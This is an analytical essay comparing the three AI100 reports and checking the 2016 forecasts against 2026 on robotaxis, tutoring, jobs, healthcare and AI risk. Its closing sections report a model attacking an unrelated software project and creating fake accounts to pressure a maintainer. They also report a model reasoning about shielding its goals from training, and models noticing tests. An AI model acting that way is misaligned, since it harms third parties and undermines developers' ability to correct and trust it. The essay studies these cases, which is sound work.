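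The claim about jobs is accurate. The panel described the first report's concerns about widespread disruption of the labour market as "premature, although still worthy of attention". It did not say the same about superintelligence in its answers on dangers and general AI. A reader could infer that view from the panel's belief that general AI was far off, and Sonenberg and Walsh may have been reporting what members thought. In Walsh's own 2017 survey, experts did not expect even odds of general AI until the 2060s. The article also leaves out the panel's sentence about losing meaningful control.

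The phrase about incompetent machines fits the recruiting tool and the Optum algorithm quite well. It does not fit disinformation, because a deepfake is dangerous when the machine works well. It also does not fit facial recognition, which threatens privacy more as it becomes more accurate.

Stanford HAI, which hosts AI100, also went a little further than the text in its announcement. It said that the panel "does not envision" superintelligent machines taking over the world, and that the real dangers are more subtle. The panel did write of "subtler dangers", but it was contrasting them with machines that spy and kill, not with superintelligence.

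### How the tone changed from 2016

| | 2016 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| How urgent harm is | Largely a future problem, which careful design could reduce | Already happening, and "urgent to think seriously about" |
| Which harms count | Bias, privacy, unsafe hardware, lost jobs and unequal gains | Bias, surveillance, disinformation and misplaced trust in AI, with less alarm about jobs |
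| General AI | Does not exist, and superhuman robots are probably impossible | Does not exist, but there is progress towards it |

The biggest change in tone was a greater sense of urgency. According to AI100, the first panel had often weighed possible harms against the better future that "careful deployment" could bring, but by 2021 many of the harms were "no longer hypothetical". The panels also disagreed about where the danger lay. The first had asked society to approach AI with an open mind and warned that fear would do damage. The second, in its annotation to that passage, blamed a "build now, see if it helps later" attitude for technology that had hurt vulnerable people and was hard to withdraw. It also supported oversight more and was less supportive of removing obstacles, although it thought the two reports broadly agreed on regulation.

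The 2021 report included a case study on military AI, which had been out of scope in 2016. It also treated disinformation as one of the main dangers, where the 2016 report had made only a few remarks about it. But it softened the first panel's boldest warning, which was about work and incomes. The second panel found that AI had so far played a very small part in rising inequality, most of which began before companies made much use of AI.

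The two panels agreed that general AI did not exist and was not close. The second panel neither repeated nor withdrew the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible. Its annotations go through the 2016 report page by page and comment on matters as small as the end of the Segway scooter, but they don't mention that claim or the "no cause for concern" finding. Russell and others had criticized those two sentences for five years, so the annotations were the obvious place to defend or correct them. The second panel was much more worried than the first about the AI of its own day. But it said little about the AI that safety researchers feared, which the first panel had offered reassurance about.

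That may help explain why safety researchers seem to have made no notable reply. Unlike the 2016 report, which had a sentence they could object to, the 2021 report left them little to complain about except how little space it gave to control. Oren Etzioni, a member of the first panel who had accused people worried about superintelligence of fearmongering, praised the new report for its measured tone and for avoiding sensationalism, according to ActuIA, a French news site about AI.

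## From the release of ChatGPT to the third report of November 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI100's next report was four years away. In the meantime, the people who run the study published *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which set out ten priorities for AI research, policy and practice. Eric Horvitz had founded the study, and his three co-authors, Vincent Conitzer, Sheila McIlraith and Peter Stone, were the current, next and previous chairs of its Standing Committee. Stone had also chaired the panel that found "no cause for concern" in 2016.

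### The ten priorities of 2024

The first priority is research into how AI systems work and where they fail. The next few are work on safety, reliability and fairness; rules that make companies report and deal with new capabilities; and action against disinformation. Two concern universities, which need access to data and computing power and are losing staff and students to industry. Other priorities are close monitoring of jobs and incomes, and diplomacy that includes authoritarian governments. The ninth, "deep currents", covers slow psychological and cultural effects, such as people coming to depend on AI companions. The tenth is "catastrophic outcomes".

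Horvitz and his co-authors wanted researchers to study catastrophes methodically, by simulating them and by "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One of their two examples was the use of AI-designed proteins to make fast-spreading pathogens. The other was a course of events that leaves people inescapably dependent on AI or ends in "irrevocable losses of human control". They wanted safeguards and failsafe designs ready in advance, constant monitoring, and laws to stop companies from deploying powerful systems that do not meet "standards of due diligence".

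They also wrote that catastrophe could come from the unforeseen consequences of "well-intentioned" uses as well as malicious ones. The 2016 panel had been reassured by machines having no goals or intent of their own, but Stone now put his name to a text that allowed for catastrophe even if neither the machine nor its user intended harm.

Control comes up in other priorities too. The first includes research that will "enable robust human guidance and oversight", and study of why AI's capabilities sometimes advance suddenly as developers make neural networks larger. The 2016 panel had not expected sudden jumps in AI's techniques, though it allowed that small improvements could occasionally change what people do with them. By 2024 the panel's chair treated sudden jumps in capability as having already happened and needing explanation.

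The advice on law changed as well. In 2016 the panel had agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, and preferred to leave each use to the agency that knew the field. A law about powerful AI systems is narrower than a law about all AI, so the two views are compatible. But such a law would apply to a system because of what it can do, whatever industry it works in, and the 2016 panel's approach did not allow for a rule like that. The proposal also has a gap, because it would apply when a company deploys a system, and a developer can use a powerful model internally for months before that.

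The essay gives no probability or date for a loss of control and does not describe the steps that would lead to one. It lists the 2016 report among its references but does not mention that report's "no cause for concern" finding. The essay describes its recommendations as "high-level and broad". People who had led the study wrote it as individuals, so it does not have the standing of a Study Panel's report. Still, it is clearer about loss of control than the 2016 and 2021 reports. In a 2014 memo, Horvitz had asked whether such an outcome was possible and had worried about unwarranted anxiety. Ten years later, he and his colleagues did not mention anxiety and wanted the outcome investigated as a priority.

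They also regretted the "growing divide" between researchers who study AI's short-term effects and those who study its long-term effects, and thought both kinds of work critically important. Stuart Russell and the other signatories of the 2015 open letter would have disagreed with little of this.

### The panel of 2026

AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. Much of it is about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired a panel of 12, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). Both earlier panels had 17 members. The new panel included Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's leading textbook with Russell, and Toby Walsh, who had also sat on the 2021 panel.

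Winter (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, names three more members, Lucie Flek, Iryna Gurevych and Iyad Rahwan, who all work in Germany. Counting Wooldridge in England and Walsh in Australia, at least five of the 12 members were based outside North America, compared with four of 17 in 2021.

The panel answered the same twelve standing questions as its predecessor, studied two more subjects in depth, and compared events since 2021 with what the previous panel had written. It summarized its findings in twelve takeaways, which *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces in full.

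Wooldridge said in a statement that since 2021 "powerful general purpose AI tools" had gone from speculation to everyday reality. In 2016, the first panel had used almost the same phrase for something that did not exist. In 2018, Barbara Grosz and Stone wrote that a general-purpose capability that people could add to any device "remains science fiction".

Wooldridge's claim was probably weaker than the one the 2016 panel had denied. A general-purpose tool can draft a contract, write a program and summarise a medical paper, but to count as general AI it would have to do all three as well as a lawyer, a programmer and a doctor. None of the twelve takeaways mentions general AI. But the panel's best argument for calm was that every application took years of separate, specialised work, and that argument no longer holds if one tool can do so many jobs.

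The panel was confident in its takeaways about AI's uses. It compared AI to the World Wide Web and wrote that AI was already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed to be beyond its reach. idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), a German press release, gives a longer version, listing these fields after journalism, music and retail as industries that technology has upended over the past 30 years. It adds that other fields whose members think they are immune will probably see fundamental change soon. The release also says that, with AI, scientific work that used to take years now takes months or weeks.

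### Risks that used to look like science fiction

The tenth takeaway bears most directly on the 2016 report. It states that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and that existing ethical concerns need ever more attention.

The takeaway does not name the risks, but they could include dangers described in two other takeaways. The panel wrote that military AI had gone from "a hypothetical point of speculation" to a transformative force in active conflicts, and that cybersecurity had become a major area of risk. The phrase "science fiction" also recalls the study's earlier reports. The 2016 panel used films and novels about hostile machines as its example of baseless fear, and the 2021 panel was pleased that the public was moving beyond "Terminator and robot overlord fears". The most natural reading of the takeaway therefore includes machines that act against people's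 wishes. This is an inference, because none of the twelve takeaways uses the terms "loss of control", "superintelligence", "existential risk" or "extinction".

"Emerging" also suggests only that the first signs of risk have appeared, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% could both sign the sentence. The 2016 panel's phrase "no cause for concern" was similarly vague, since it did not specify how small a chance would justify being unconcerned.

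The takeaway on cybersecurity is more precise. It describes cybersecurity as a major area for "the abuse of AI", and then as a possible area in which "powerful AI systems might cause real-world harms". The first phrase implies a human abuser, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank, while in the second the AI systems themselves cause the harm. The panel may have meant accidents, systems that knowingly go against their developers' intent, or both.

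Constantin singles out the report's evidence that AI systems have found serious security flaws in code. A company can use such a system to find and repair flaws in its own software, but an attacker can run it on the same software and exploit a flaw before the company repairs it. Because an attacker needs only one open flaw, the company has to find and fix every serious one.

This skill could also matter for control. Rodney Brooks's Roomba could safely be indifferent to people because it was weak, but skill at breaking into computers would help make an indifferent machine strong. Suppose someone gives an AI system a long task and a restriction on its network access gets in the way. A system that can't find security flaws has to stop or ask for help, while one that can find them is able to remove the restriction, and whether it does so depends on how well its developers have trained it.

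The first Standing Committee put military AI out of scope, the second panel gave it a case study, and the third made it one of twelve headline findings. The 2016 panel's reassurance about "humankind" could not have covered weapons, because the panel had not studied them. An army at war also has strong reasons to let machines decide faster than people can follow, because an enemy that does so gains an advantage. The third panel's summary does not discuss this or identify the conflicts it refers to.

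The third panel went further than the second on fake images and recordings. In 2021, the second panel feared that deepfakes would destroy people's shared sense of what is true. The 2026 takeaway treats part of this as having happened: AI-generated material has "ended the century-old assumption" that photographs and audio and video recordings are inherently trustworthy as evidence. Courts and newspapers can still check where a recording came from, but now they have to, and a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

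### Who decides

Several of the takeaways concern political control of AI. The panel found that a small number of American and Chinese organisations develop the most advanced systems, and that other countries worry about who will own and have access to them. It described AI governance as fragmented and increasingly a matter of national security, with "little international consensus among states on its direction". It added that AI is reshaping the lives of billions of people who have had little say in how companies develop and deploy it.

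Horvitz and his co-authors had called in 2024 for diplomacy with all nations on AI safety and human rights. The 2026 findings suggest that such diplomacy had not achieved much. Concentration could make an agreement easier, because few parties would have to sign it. But when governments treat AI as a matter of national security, each has reason to suspect that limiting its own developers will help its rival. The 2016 advice to let existing agencies handle each use does not help, because neither the Food and Drug Administration nor the Federal Aviation Administration can negotiate such an agreement with China.

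Americans had an unusual chance to have a say on AI a week before the report came out, and Constantin noted that they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These were votes on buildings, and people may have been thinking about electricity bills and water, so we can infer little from them about how voters would want a laboratory to train its models.

### Limits to scaling

The panel called the past five years the "scaling era". Scaling means building AI systems with ever more computing power and data, and the panel credited it with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. The panel also thought the method was running into limits, because developers are short of new, high-quality data and the computing power for the largest models costs too much.

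Cost becomes a problem even if adding computing power keeps improving models, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power improves a model by the same amount. A developer who goes from a $1 million training run to a $1 billion one gets three such improvements. The next improvement requires a $10 billion run, and the one after that requires a $100 billion run.

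Continued spending on AI depends partly on returns, and the panel was sceptical about them. "AI is not yet paying its way," it wrote, and it saw no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. It also found that investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms, was propping up parts of the American economy, and was raising fears of a financial bubble. The chip maker Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025.

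The 2021 panel had reached a similar view when much less money was involved, calling AI's economic significance "comparatively small" relative to expectations. Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the first panel, told GeekWire that this might understate AI's significance, because AI is often a component of products that companies such as Apple, Amazon and Google sell under other names. His objection may still have some force, since national statistics do not separate out the value that AI adds to a product. It applies less easily to companies that have spent heavily on AI, because they should be able to see in their own accounts whether the spending paid off.

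A poor return on AI spending would not make AI safe, because an unprofitable model can find security flaws as well as a profitable one. The return matters for safety mainly because it affects how long the spending can continue, and so how soon much more capable systems might arrive.

The panel did not conclude that AI is about to slow down, despite the headline on Constantin's article that scaling is "running out of road". It expected developers to turn to better algorithms, smaller models and more "inference-time compute", the computing power a model uses while answering. With more of it, a model can work through a problem in many steps before replying, and may try several approaches and check them against each other. This does not require a larger model or more text. It shifts computing from one enormous training run to each question, so people can use a great deal on a hard problem and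 almost none on an easy one.

The panel found that AI was speeding up scientific research, but its takeaways do not cover whether AI could also speed up the research that produces better AI. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this feedback. If AI doubled the speed of research once and had no further effect, progress would be faster but steady. An explosion would require each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. Shortages of data, chips or electricity could interrupt this process at any stage.

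The panel seems to have known that its findings would not last. In its final takeaway, it called the pace of the previous five years unprecedented and added that, if this continued, "we should expect the next five years to surprise us just as much". The panel also warned readers that the report would be "out of date by the time you read it".

### Why insiders underestimated scaling

Wooldridge presented the report at Stanford on 18 November. According to the outline in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the talk was to close with the 2021 panel's predictions and the question of why "the field's own insiders underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go". The outline gives no answer, but the earlier reports and the 2024 essay suggest two.

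The 2021 panel expected deep learning to run into limits on computing power, data and reliability. It treated the limit on computing power as a technical barrier, when it was a problem of money. The limit was real at 2021 budgets, but the panel does not seem to have expected companies to raise those budgets as far as they did. That depended on investors, about whom AI researchers have no special knowledge.

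The panel's members may also not have been close enough to the work. Littman and colleagues had presented their report as an "insider's" perspective, from experts "firmly rooted within the field". But by then a few companies were building the largest models, and a professor of AI could be an insider to the field without being an insider to those models. Horvitz and his co-authors more or less conceded this in 2024, when they asked for better access so that university researchers could deal with key issues "when they first arise rather than when it is too late".

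This was also the second such mistake. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, recalled that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning either. Both times, the experts expected too little progress, and their calm about the more distant dangers rested partly on that expectation. Two cases do not establish a rule, and AI researchers have often erred in the other direction, as in a prediction about transport in 2020 that the 2021 panel cited as too optimistic. But the two cases are a reason to discount reassurance that depends on progress being slow.

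They also give reason to doubt the third panel's forecast about scaling, which cites two of the same obstacles as the second panel's, data and computing power. The forecast may be right this time, because spending has grown from sums that were large for a research laboratory in 2021 to sums that are large for whole economies, and nobody can keep multiplying it by ten. The third panel was also more careful, since it expected AI to keep advancing by other means.

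### The argument over "handoverism"

On the day of Wooldridge's talk, the Financial Times carried *The Dangers of AI "Handoverism"*. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the report's authors argue that society should see AI deployment as a collective choice, not a technological inevitability, and that people therefore have to be "kept in the loop".

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI and let it decide the future of the species. The term was new to most people, and the argument spread quickly that month. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described a conversation with someone building AI at one of the large laboratories. This person did not want AI to rule over people, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and saw no other outcome once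 it arrived. He considered AI rule "still much better" than everyone dying.

His argument has two disputed premises. The first is that nobody can stop or delay superintelligence. The AI100 authors disagree, since they call deployment a choice. The 2021 panel had also criticized stories in which technology shapes society and people can only watch, but it was criticizing people who feared AI. The second premise is that the only alternative to a benevolent ruler is extinction. If people could keep AI under control, or do without superintelligence for longer, they would not have to choose between the two.

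It is uncertain how many people hold the view. Williams cites an estimate by one writer, Teslo, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. The figure depends heavily on whether it includes people who, like Teslo's acquaintance, expect a handover but don't want it.

By late November the dispute had reached the heads of companies. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that they clashed over whether people should willingly step aside. According to Williams, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who was lead author on the 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning, then denied that he or his company supports a handover. Williams did not believe him, and thought that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by the company's other leaders made it reasonable to infer such support.

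The subject leads unexpectedly back to loss of control, an item on Horvitz's original list. In a handover, people would give up control on purpose rather than lose it against their wishes. The result could be the same, because people who had permanently given up the power to correct a machine would have no remedy if they had misjudged its values. The 2024 essay's phrase "inescapable dependencies" describes this danger well. The 2016 panel discussed the danger only in the form of a hostile robot, but a handover could cause it without one.

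### The three reports compared

According to ActuIA, Gillian Hadfield of the 2021 panel said when its report came out that the first report had been "very focused on technical progress and only briefly addressed risks and challenges". Each later panel devoted more space to risks. The table shows how the panels' positions changed on the issues safety researchers have cared about most. Its last column draws on the twelve takeaways and on Wooldridge's statement.

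| | 2016 report | 2021 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Eight areas of life in a typical North American city up to 2030, without military uses | Societies worldwide, through twelve standing questions and two from workshops | The same twelve standing questions and two subjects in depth |
| Most serious dangers | Lost jobs and unequal gains, bias, loss of privacy, and public fear of AI | Misplaced trust in AI and in statistics, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine | Cyberattacks, military AI, fake images and recordings, and control of AI by a few American and Chinese organisations |
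| General AI | Does not exist, and superhuman robots are probably impossible | Does not exist, but there is progress towards it | General-purpose tools are an everyday reality, and no takeaway mentions general AI |
| Extreme risk | "No cause for concern" about an imminent threat to humankind | Losing meaningful control is becoming "more concerning" | Risks once seen as science fiction are "now emerging", but no takeaway names loss of control or extinction |

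## The 2016 report's expectations checked against December 2026

About three-quarters of the fifteen years the panel considered have passed. Some of its forecasts can now be judged, although others were vague or have four more years to run. The panel correctly predicted several obstacles that would slow AI in the physical world, but was less accurate about what software would be able to do.

### Self-driving cars

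The panel was boldest about transportation. It wrote in AI100's first report that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace" (page 7), and it cited a prediction that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020 (page 20). The article cited for that prediction gave a figure of 10 million cars in its headline.

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, is the largest driverless taxi company in the United States. It provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It had 13 operating areas in November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A software recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 of its vehicles (eWeek, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*), so its fleet was probably in the thousands.

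Driverless taxis are far from commonplace. Half a million rides a week across 13 areas is an average of about 5,500 a day in each. If a typical area has three million people who each make three trips a day, driverless taxis provide about one trip in 1,600. The panel also expected that people in cities would own fewer cars and live further from work, and that traffic jams and parking problems would become "obsolete" (page 6). There are too few driverless taxis to have caused much of that yet.

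The panel's expectation that cars would become better drivers than people has held up much better. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That rate is 82% below Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. The benchmark includes an upward adjustment for the approximately 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

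These are the company's own figures, but outside researchers found something similar. The US-based Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles and only 64 Waymo crashes, so its results for single cities are uncertain. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

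The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out two limits of the IIHS study. Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash, and the injury rate makes their driving look safer than it is. Waymo's driverless cars also did not use freeways during the study period, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's own human benchmark also excludes freeways.

In 2026, Waymo restricted its freeway service after incidents in the spring, recalled the vehicles in June, and gradually brought the service back from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November,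 calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country. It told Sataua that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

The panel foresaw this kind of reaction, writing that accidents in self-driving cars might be rarer than human drivers' accidents but would "attract more attention" (page 42). It also wrote that nobody yet knew how much better than people the cars would have to be (page 20), which is still in dispute ten years later. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that robotaxis would have to be "magnitudes safer" than people for companies to expand. He also warned that Waymo keeps changing its software, so its record over many past miles may not apply to the cars on the road today.

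Self-driving trucks are further behind. The panel thought they were likely to be on the road in a typical city by 2030, but California did not approve testing of heavy ones until 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The same rules let the police cite driverless cars for traffic violations. The panel had worried that cities would lose ticket income if driverless cars always obeyed the law (page 48), but this does not seem to be a pressing problem so far.

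### Tutors in schools

The panel expected schools and families to use much more tutoring software by 2030, provided schools could combine it well with face-to-face teaching. It did not expect software to replace teachers. It attributed slow adoption up to 2016 to a lack of money and a lack of "solid evidence" that the software helps students learn (page 31).

Researchers have since produced some of that evidence, but the results are mixed. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (June 2026) that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The gain was larger than students there typically make in a year, and stronger students gained the most.

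*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy's online lessons. Students who also had an AI tutor made small gains, similar to those of students who had only the lessons. Those given the tutor rarely used it, so the trial mainly shows that students may ignore optional help.

The third result comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (October 2026), in which Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

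The first two trials suggest that the panel's proviso was important. The tutor helped where teachers led its use and made little difference where students could choose not to use it. The university trial complicates this, because the tutor there was part of the course and grades still fell. Students may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, but the fall in grades alone doesn't establish this. A city school board in 2026 therefore still lacks clear evidence for a decision, much as it did in 2016. The panel was right that teachers would remain, and its proviso was more useful than its general optimism about personalised lessons.

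### Tasks and jobs

The panel expected AI to replace "tasks rather than jobs in the near term" and employment to change gradually (page 38). Erik Brynjolfsson, the panel's economist, tested this in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, published with Chandar and Chen in August 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

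The first half of this result supports the panel, but the second half shows a weakness in its distinction between tasks and jobs. Suppose a law firm's partners spend a tenth of their time searching documents and its newest lawyers spend most of theirs. Software that takes over the searching changes the partners' work slightly, but the firm may then hire fewer beginners. Although the software has replaced only a task, the effect on a graduate looking for work is the same as if it had replaced a job. The panel had noticed that software was already doing parts of first-year lawyers' work, but it did not consider how this might affect people starting out.

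However, AI may not be the cause of the gap. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and found that employers had also hired fewer young people in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). If a weak economy makes all employers cautious, beginners suffer first, whether or not software can do their work. The Stanford comparison separates exposed occupations from others, so a general slump cannot easily explain the whole gap, but exposed occupations could have had other problems. The two countries may also differ.

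The panel's forecast about jobs has been reasonably accurate so far. The panel also warned that, in the long run, most people's labour might be worth too little to live on, and these results do not show whether this will happen.

### Homes, hospitals and the forecasts still open

The panel was more cautious about robots in the home. It said early hopes for new kinds of home robot had mostly not been met, and it blamed hardware that was expensive and hard to build. Cheap, safe robot arms had recently reached hundreds of laboratories, and the panel thought their research on handling objects would be useful in homes "perhaps around 2025" (page 25). In December 2026, a robot that can cook dinner or tidy a kitchen is still not an ordinary household purchase. But the panel was predicting when the research would become applicable, and a few working machines could be enough to meet that prediction.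 Its broader judgement, that the cost of reliable machinery would keep robots to narrow uses, is easier to defend.

In healthcare, the panel was unusually clear that the next fifteen years would "probably not bring fully automated radiology" (page 27). It reasoned that recognising a liver in a scan is much easier than deciding whether a slightly darker smudge in it might be cancer, and that strict rules apply to the second kind of judgement. If a radiologist has to look at every scan anyway, even excellent software saves little time. It can still help by putting the most urgent scans first or giving a second opinion, which were the uses the panel expected. The panel also hoped that software would learn from millions of patient records which treatment suits whom. The Optum algorithm, which underestimated how ill Black patients were, shows that such records may measure the wrong thing.

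Several forecasts cannot be settled before the end of the decade. The table gives a test for each.

| Domain | What the panel expected by about 2030 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | People in cities own fewer cars, and parking stops being a problem | Car ownership in ordinary cities, including those without robotaxis in 2026 |
| Home and service robots | Robots deliver parcels, clean offices and improve security | Whether ordinary businesses use them routinely or only in trials |
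| Healthcare | Software sorts or double-checks scans, but radiology is not fully automatic | Whether hospitals act on scans that no radiologist has seen |
| Education | Tutoring software and virtual reality spread widely, and teachers remain | How often students use them, beyond how many schools buy them |
| Public safety | Cities rely heavily on surveillance cameras, drones and predictive policing | How many police forces use each tool, and how many have given it up |
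| Employment | AI replaces people who drive taxis and trucks | The number of paid drivers in cities where driverless vehicles operate |

The transportation forecast looks the least likely to come true in full. Even if Waymo's rides doubled every year until the end of 2030, a sixteenfold increase, they would make up only about one trip in 100 on the assumptions above.

### Specialised applications and general-purpose models

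The panel based all its forecasts on the expectation that progress would come one application at a time, with years of specialised work on each. Driving has followed this pattern closely. Google's project started in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added cities one by one. Even after hundreds of millions of miles, its cars' skill on city streets did not reliably carry over to a closed lane on a freeway.

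Software has not followed the pattern. The tutor in Sierra Leone runs on Gemini, a general-purpose model that people also use for writing and programming. Gemini's makers had to adapt it for lessons, but they did not have to build a new system just for school mathematics. This undermines the panel's reasoning more than any missed date does, because the panel assumed that each application would continue to need as much work as it did with the methods of 2016.

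The mistake also affected the panel's prediction that people would concentrate on what machines do less well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression" (page 42). By 2026 AI was already transforming creative work and mathematics, as the third AI100 panel found, while driverless cars still had trouble with roadworks. The 2016 panel had ranked these abilities roughly by how hard they are for people, which turned out to be a poor guide to how hard they are for machines.

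The report did better when it extended trends already visible in 2016. It noted that researchers were moving from systems that respond to fixed commands towards systems that can hold a conversation (page 15). For entertainment, it expected conversation with machines to become steadily more human-like, and new tools to let amateurs make high-quality music and films (page 41). The panel got these forecasts right without having to predict that one model would do all of these things.

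The panel expected older AI methods to return, and there is some evidence that they have. Current models try several approaches to a problem before answering, which resembles the search methods of early AI. But people have mostly added such methods to very large neural networks, and most of these systems' ability still comes from the networks.

The panel was wrong to expect specialisation everywhere, though it may remain the rule where mistakes can injure people and a company needs millions of miles of evidence before regulators trust its machine.

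### Whether any machine has long-term goals

The panel also took comfort that no machine had "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent". It did not define the phrase, but the wording suggests a test. A goal is long-term if it guides a system across different tasks and conversations. It is self-sustaining if the system acts to keep it, for instance by avoiding changes that would remove it. The system has intent if it chooses actions because they serve the goal. Researchers can check this by blocking one route to the goal and seeing whether the system finds another.

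A chess program passes only the last part of this test. It picks moves because they help it win, and it finds new ones when its opponent blocks its plan, but it does nothing to preserve winning as its goal.

A language model usually begins each conversation afresh, but its network lasts from one conversation to the next. Training changes the network by strengthening whatever behaviour scored well, so a goal could last by surviving training. Suppose a model tends to be careful with people's files, and a training exercise rewards only speed. If the model works carefully, it scores badly and training weakens its carefulness. If it instead works fast *in order to* avoid being changed, training is likely to weaken that tendency less, and the carefulness may return afterwards. A model that reasoned and acted this way would be sustaining its own goal.

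Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, studied GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), it reported that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

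This is close to the "self-sustaining" part of the panel's phrase, and nothing like it existed in 2016. But it may not be evidence of a lasting goal. The model reasoned like this only occasionally, whereas a lasting goal should appear fairly steadily. Models also learn from human writing that includes many discussions of how an AI might protect its goals from training, so GLM-5.3 may have been repeating a familiar argument that had little influence on its actions. Researchers could test for such influence by changing what a model believes about its training and seeing whether its actions change too.

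A third reading is that the goals do not count because they belonged to the developers. This is correct if "self-sustaining" means that the machine invented the goal. It is not very reassuring, though, because the model was acting on what it believed its developers wanted, and a model that was mistaken about this could prevent training from correcting the mistake.

Stronger evidence of something like intent comes from a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026),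 called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute then replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often during the task. When the researchers asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful, so ignorance of the harm is a poor explanation for its behaviour.

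None of this shows that the model had a long-term goal. It was working on a task that people had given it, and the replays tested whether it would attack again in the same situation, not whether it would pursue the same aim in a different one. The fake accounts seem to have been a way to complete a single task. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become either better behaved or better at noticing tests.

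On a strict reading, the panel's sentence still holds, because neither Apollo nor the UK institute has shown a machine that has a lasting goal and acts on it. Apollo saw signs that a model might protect a goal, but did not show that the goal was stable or guided the model's actions. The UK institute saw a model take elaborate action, but there was no sign that its aim lasted beyond the task.

The sentence is much less reassuring than it was in 2016. Claude Mythos 5 chose to attack a stranger's project, which nobody had asked it to target, in pursuit of an ordinary goal it had been given. 2026 is well inside the period the report covered, though the panel could fairly reply that the sentence was about the near future and that ten years is longer than that.

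### What experts think now

Unlike the warnings of 2014, several of those made in 2026 include dates, some of which fall before the end of the panel's period. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", according to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026). Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called that estimate "not unreasonable".

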